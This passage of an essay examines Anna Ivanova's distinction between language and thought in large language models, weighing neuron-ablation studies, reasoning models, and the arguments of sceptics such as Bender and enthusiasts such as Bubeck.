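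| Neurons disrupted | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain (%) | Fall in accuracy on tasks in other domains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

This result is much clearer than that of Hanna and colleagues. The larger models may be more modular, but the studies also differ in other ways. Han and colleagues looked only at the most important neurons, while Hanna and colleagues looked at whole circuits. Several of the language tasks in the later study also test some form of grammatical agreement, so it is not surprising that they share neurons. Han and colleagues found that similar wording did not fully explain the overlap between tasks.

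Their formula gives a neuron a score of zero if it responds identically to both versions, even if the model needs that neuron to read the question. The method therefore finds neurons that distinguish the two answers, but it can miss neurons that all the tasks use. This may help explain why disrupting the language neurons barely affected performance on the reasoning tasks, even though the models received those tasks as text too.

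The match with the brain is also partly assumed, because many of the 46 tasks have not been tested in a brain scanner. Ivanova was not an author, but the study is not independent of her and her collaborators, since Evelina Fedorenko co-wrote it and two of the social tasks come from Ivanova's EWoK benchmark.

For comparison, Han and colleagues examined GPT-2, a 2019 model that could not do the reasoning tasks. It separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. If that holds up, separating language from the rest is not enough to make a model reason well. Only the models that could do the tasks had the finer divisions, but the study does not show whether these divisions helped the models reason or were a by-product of learning to reason. Han and colleagues suggest that they help, because separate neurons keep different computations from interfering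 with one another, but they leave the link between modularity and performance to future work.

### Two readings of reasoning models

Fedorenko, one of Ivanova's closest collaborators, has changed her mind about reasoning in neural networks. In November 2025, she told MIT News (*The cost of thinking*) that until recently she had been among those who thought neural networks that could reason were "a long ways off". Then reasoning models appeared and did much better at tasks such as maths problems and writing code.

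In a study described in the article, Andrea Gregor de Varda, Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same seven types of problem. The researchers timed the people and counted the tokens that the models produced before answering. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. Arithmetic required the least effort from both, and puzzles about transforming coloured grids required the most. This shows that similar problems are hard for people and models, but the two may solve them in different ways, since many different methods need more steps for harder problems.

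Reasoning models also pose a problem for anyone who separates language from thought, because they appear to reason in words. De Varda argues that the real computation probably takes place in some abstract, non-linguistic form, since the written steps often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right. The errors do suggest that the text isn't all of the reasoning. But de Varda also says that models became far stronger once they could break problems into parts, so producing the text evidently helps.

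These models bear out some parts of the 2024 forecast better than others. Mahowald and colleagues advised against expecting one model, trained only to predict words, to handle everything. Their view that predicting words alone appeared insufficient has held up well, since developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They also recommended outside tools such as code interpreters, which developers now use widely.

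The point about a single model has held up less well. The paper expected modular designs to be more promising than larger models, and suggested that building in the division might be the safest route. Reasoning models gained much of their ability within one network, without a separate reasoning component. The forecast could still prove right if modules emerge within that network, which the results from Han and colleagues make plausible. But the six models they studied were ordinary chat models, so their results can't show whether training for reasoning creates such modules or depends on them.

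Ivanova does not appear to have made a public statement like Fedorenko's. Her fullest known remarks on reasoning are from May 2024, before the first reasoning models came out. She had less to take back, because she had left open whether LLMs could reason symbolically and had said in the paper she co-led that functional competence was not out of reach for language-based models. The advice to build in a separation between language and reasoning is harder to reconcile with later developments, and she does not seem to have publicly revised it.

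## Where Ivanova stands between sceptics and enthusiasts

In TechTalks' *To understand language models, we must separate “language” from “thought”* (2023), Ivanova traced both awe at LLMs and dismissal of them to "equating language and thought", the confusion behind the two fallacies. But the leading figures on each side have better arguments, some of which do not depend on that confusion.

### The case against understanding

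The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors have made the best-known case that LLMs understand nothing. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Alexander Koller defined meaning as a relation between language and something outside it. The relation is a set of pairs, M ⊆ E × I, each matching an expression *e* with a communicative intent *i*, which is what the speaker wants to convey. They defined understanding as working out *i* from *e*. They argued that a model trained only on text cannot learn this relation, however much text it gets, because its training data contains expressions without the intents.

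They illustrated this with a story about two English speakers on separate desert islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and starts answering in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't give useful advice because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with anything.

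Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the term "stochastic parrot" a year later, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They described an LLM as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how likely they are to combine, without any reference to meaning, which readers supply themselves. Much of the paper is about the harms of LLMs, including the energy that training uses and the prejudices that models absorb from the web.

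On the podcast Brain Inspired (*BI 144 Emily M. Bender and Ev Fedorenko*, 2022), Bender gave an example of how much people add to the words they read or hear. The sentence "Have that report on my desk by Friday" can be parsed in 32 ways. In one, the report is about the desk, and in another, Friday is the report's author. People notice only one reading because they combine the words with what they know about offices and the speaker. Bender has not softened this view as models have improved. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, she and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe chatbots as machines that extrude synthetic text.

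Noam Chomsky's complaint is about deep learning's value to science rather than whether models understand language. In a 2019 interview that Mahowald and colleagues quote, he said deep learning tells you "zero" about human language and compared it to a bulldozer, which is useful to have but explains nothing.

### The case for general intelligence

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, is the best-known statement of the enthusiasts' view. They gave an early version of GPT-4 problems in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and psychology, and concluded that it could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In one problem, they asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable pile. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square and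 resting the laptop on top.

In 2024, James Robinson, the host of Multiverses, presented Ivanova with a thought experiment from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Suppose a model reads a new mystery novel up to the point where the detective names the murderer, and predicts the name correctly. Sutskever argues that the model must have followed the story to predict that word. His argument challenges Bender and Koller's assumption that predicting text requires only knowledge of text.

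More recent supporters go further and say the models reveal something about human thought. In an interview for *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking*, one scientist whose team had built on research into how AI models represent faces said ChatGPT "radically demystifies thinking".

### Sounding as if someone is there

Ivanova first argued publicly against the enthusiasts after a former Google engineer said in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA had a sense of self, because it could write eloquently about its emotions. In an article for The Conversation, Ivanova and Mahowald argued that a model's statements about its own feelings are not good evidence that it has them, because people automatically imagine a mind behind any fluent sentence. They did not try to settle whether a machine could be sentient.

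To show how this happens, they asked GPT-3 to continue a sentence about peanut butter and pineapples. It wrote that the two were a great combination, sweet and savoury. A person who said this would probably have tried it, but GPT-3 had never tasted anything. When they gave it the opening "Peanut butter and feathers taste great together because", it wrote just as fluently that both have a nutty flavour.

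The feathers prompt is a little unfair, since it states that the combination tastes great and leaves the model only to explain why. Two prompts also show little about what GPT-3 knew about food. But the argument about LaMDA requires only an example of a model producing a convincing report of an experience it hasn't had, and the pineapple answer provides one.

Ivanova and Mahowald added that the same habit of taking fluent speech as a sign of intelligence harms people, because listeners tend to underrate those who have a foreign accent, speak a less prestigious dialect, use sign language or stutter.

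Self-reports may be worth slightly more than the article allowed. In a 2025 *Quanta Magazine* interview, *Will AI Ever Understand Language Like Humans?*, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick agreed that nothing in the training described there forces a model to explain itself accurately. But when her laboratory compared models' explanations with their behaviour, the two matched more often than she had expected. Researchers have no similar way to check a model's report of a feeling.

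Ivanova returned to the subject in the 2023 interview with The Evolving Leader, using the example of Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that played a therapist by saying it was sorry, asking for more and repeating people's words back to them. Its rules were simple and its makers knew exactly how they worked, but users still got the impression that it cared. Ivanova also described a mental-health service that used chatbots in place of human volunteers for some users. People liked the replies, but their satisfaction and trust fell when they learned that a machine had written them.

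Ivanova concluded that it is easy to train a system to sound caring, but hard to train one whose empathy people would still recognise as empathy once they knew it was a machine. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that people want comfort from someone who can share their situation. The replies themselves were no worse after users found out that a machine had written them. If empathy has to come from a fellow human, no improvement in the models could count as progress towards it. Ivanova also asked the more practical question of why anyone would want to build such a system, and whether it would help people or only seem to.

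### Forecasts of a thing without a definition

In the same interview, Ivanova complained about predictions of AGI. She had just seen someone on Twitter announce that it was coming soon and then, when asked what AGI was, reply that this was a very hard question that people disagreed on. She proposed instead to list the abilities that make people intelligent and ask how far machines have come with each. She included language, mathematics and logic, social understanding, planning, and acting in the physical world, where picking up a cup is harder for a machine than multiplying long numbers.

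The complaint is fair to the person on Twitter but less so to Bubeck and colleagues. They took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by a group of psychologists, which described it as a general capacity that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. Mahowald and colleagues attribute the "sparks" claim to the fallacy that good language means good thought. But Bubeck and colleagues inferred intelligence from success at problems that mostly fall under functional competence, not from fluency.

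The better criticism is that they tested GPT-4 largely on problems they had made up themselves and relied largely on their own judgment of the answers. On Multiverses, Ivanova mentioned puzzles much like the one with the eggs, about which objects can stand on which. She said people posted ChatGPT's impressive answers soon after its release, but that a slight change to the problem could produce "total nonsense". She did not cite a study and was talking about early versions of ChatGPT, so her remark is a reason to test such answers with variations, not a finding about GPT-4.

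When Robinson raised the mystery-novel argument, Ivanova did not respond to it directly but discussed how models divide words into tokens. Her rules for testing models suggest a reply, though this is a reconstruction. The novel would have to be new, as Robinson himself pointed out, and mystery writers have habits that a model could exploit, such as making the least likely character guilty. Researchers could write several versions in which the clues point to different people. A model that named the right person each time would show that it can follow a plot and reason about evidence. It might still fail at other things, so success on Sutskever's example would establish two important abilities but not general understanding.

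In 2023, Ivanova predicted that LLMs would probably end up as "yet another tool", like the calculator, and not as a general intelligence. They have since become good at many of the things on her list, including mathematics and planning, so the comparison with a calculator now looks too modest.

### What the models have learned about language

Ivanova's main evidence against the sceptics is grammatical. Mahowald and colleagues use the sentence "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table". A program that only counts pairs of neighbouring words could learn that "keys are" is more common than "keys is", but that wouldn't help here because six words separate the noun from its verb. To choose "are" reliably, a model has to treat "the keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet" as a unit whose main noun is "keys". Linguists call this hierarchical structure. LLMs choose the right verb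 well above chance, although some linguists had argued that no system could learn such structure from strings of words alone.

A sceptic might suspect that the models have only noticed which nouns and verbs occur together. To rule this out, researchers tested them on nonsense such as "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair", which has to continue with "sleep" and not "sleeps". Models did well on such sentences in several languages. In another study, researchers gave BERT, a 2018 model, invented words in phrases such as "the blick" and "they dax", and checked whether it treated "blick" as a noun and "dax" as a verb. It did so only partly, and needed repeated examples.

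Mahowald and colleagues also cite a study of GPT-2, which found that the model often reused sequences of up to four words from its training text, but most of its longer sequences were new. This disproves the idea that such models only copy, but it is weaker evidence against the stochastic parrot view, since stitching short pieces together would also produce new text. The tests with nonsense sentences and invented words are stronger evidence against that view, because passing them requires categories such as noun and subject.

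These results answer part of Chomsky's complaint. If a network can learn hierarchical structure from text, linguists can infer that people might not need inborn knowledge of it. But most LLMs learn from far more text than any child hears, and a network flexible enough to learn almost any pattern would not explain why human languages have the patterns they do. Mahowald and colleagues accept the point about quantity and recommend experiments with more realistic amounts of data.

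Ivanova has at times sounded close to Bender on what models might learn beyond grammar. In McGovern Institute's *What powerful new bots like ChatGPT tell us about intelligence* (2023), she said that models know nothing about the world except what they can gather "from how words go together". She added, "You need a multimodal system to carry out truly intelligent behavior," meaning one that learns from more than text. The 2024 paper is more open to the idea that a model could acquire much of functional competence from text. On Multiverses, Ivanova also said of the models, "They're not terrible," defending them against people who judge one capacity by another when they call a model terrible after a wrong sum.

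### Can there be meaning without reference?

The sceptics' most serious objection is that Ivanova concedes too much even on language. If meaning is a relation between words and the world, a model that has only words has no meanings, and its formal competence is just a command of grammar.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised a version of this in *The Difference Between Speaking and Thinking* (2023). In the example, three balls in a row are coloured green, blue and blue. A person asked for "the second blue ball" takes the last one, but a chatbot might choose the middle one, which is blue and second in the row. Marcus concluded that claims about LLMs' language ability are overstated, since language includes semantics. Ivanova replied that the example requires someone to picture a scene, so it "is not really about language proper; it's about language use".

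Her reply is only half convincing. Finding the ball requires a scene, but the two readings differ in how the words combine. Either "second" applies to "blue ball" as a whole, or "second" and "blue" each describe the ball separately. Under the 2024 paper's definition, combining words correctly is part of formal competence, so a chatbot that consistently chose the wrong reading would have a problem with language itself.

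Ivanova does not appear to have answered Bender and Koller's broader argument directly, but her work suggests a reply. Tests with nonsense sentences show that grammar does not depend on reference, so most of the abilities she attributes to the models do not depend on Bender being wrong. If the human language network also builds only a shallow meaning, as Ivanova and her co-authors argued in 2025, a model can resemble that network in how it handles word meanings without having reference. However, the "meaning" in formal competence is then much thinner than what Bender and Koller had in mind. They could add that the human network at least passes its results to systems that do deal with the world.

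Evelina Fedorenko discussed much of this with Bender on Brain Inspired. Ivanova did not take part, but Fedorenko's position was close to the one she and Ivanova published a few months later. Both guests agreed that fluent language does not imply thought, but they disagreed about what the models have learned. Fedorenko thought that LLMs were already a decent "language module", which engineers could connect to separate systems for mathematics or social reasoning. Bender said that they capture some things about language, but not enough to serve as such a module. She also saw no value in building a general intelligence, and preferred tools for particular jobs, such as transcribing speech or matching patients to clinical trials.

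They also disagreed about how much a learner can get from words alone. Fedorenko pointed out that people blind from birth know much the same things about colours as sighted people, and understand the difference between "glance" and "glare". She took this to mean that language carries a good deal of information about what things look like. Bender objected that comparing blind people to language models is dehumanising, and that blind people have many other ways of experiencing the world and sharing it with others. Given her objection, the evidence suggests that someone who already has a language rooted in experience can use it to learn about things they have never perceived, but not that a system without any experience could begin to learn this way.

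### Does success make the distinction idle?

An enthusiast can accept everything Ivanova says about the brain and still find the distinction useless for judging models. They can argue that if one system writes well, solves maths problems and answers questions about people, it hardly matters that a human brain would use different areas for each.

Ivanova answers that the distinction helps to explain results. She told the McGovern Institute in 2024 that many tests mix formal and functional competence, which makes it hard to tell why a model succeeds or fails. A model that gets a word problem wrong may have misread the question or miscalculated, and each error has a different remedy. She was still using the distinction in a 2025 talk for the Association for Psychological Science. But her argument weakens as models fail less often, because developers then have less need to classify the failures.

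Another reason she gave the McGovern Institute is that differences in a system's internal structure generally affect its behaviour. She said a model organised more like the brain "might be more aligned with humans down the road". Two systems with the same test scores could behave differently in untested situations, but Ivanova offered this as a possibility and did not describe an actual case.

The distinction also gives Ivanova less ground to resist the enthusiasts than it may seem, because her doubts about LLMs depend on the evidence. If a model passed well-controlled tests of every part of functional competence, she would have to grant that it had that competence, although she has not said so herself. Bender and Koller would not have to grant that the same model understood anything if it had learned only from text.

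Pavlick takes a similar position but is more doubtful about words like "understanding". She told Quanta Magazine that the word is shorthand for a collection of things, one of which may simply be being human. She expects it to break up into smaller concepts that scientists can define, and refuses to say whether models think, because in some respects they do. Ivanova has already proposed the main division, between language and everything else.

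### Colleagues who doubt the division

Some of Ivanova's colleagues question whether that is the right place. She appeared with several of them in a symposium at the Cognitive Science Society's 2025 meeting. *The role of language in human and machine intelligence*, by Lupyan, Zettersten and colleagues, describes the symposium in a set of abstracts. In hers, Ivanova concludes from results like those of EWoK that language alone "might be insufficient" for learning about the physical world or using that knowledge. She also reports brain scans showing areas that respond when people judge meaning, whether they are looking at sentences or pictures. These areas lie next to the language network but are distinct from both it and the multiple demand network.

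Gary Lupyan, Hunter Gentry and Martin Zettersten give language a much larger role. They argue that it is no coincidence that the breakthrough in AI came from training on language. People use language to talk about everything from feelings to recipes to scientific findings, so a network has to learn about all of these to get better at predicting language. They think words also push a general-purpose learner towards abstract concepts that it can reuse in reasoning, and that language helps human minds in the same way.

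This is compatible with Ivanova's brain-scan studies, which do not show whether the concepts would have formed without language. The success of LLMs shows that language is a rich source of knowledge, but a network trained on an equally varied record of something else, such as video, might learn many of the same concepts. Researchers cannot settle the question by studying LLMs alone and would have to compare the two kinds of network.

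The other speakers were more cautious. Thomas Griffiths discussed tasks on which models do worse when they write out their reasoning. Sean Trott found that LLMs are somewhat sensitive to what characters in a story believe, but less so than most people. He also asked whether a test designed for people measures the same thing in a model. That doubt applies to Ivanova's methods as well as to the enthusiasts' claims, because she compares people and models on the same questions. Control conditions can rule out particular shortcuts, but a correct answer may still reflect different abilities in people and models.
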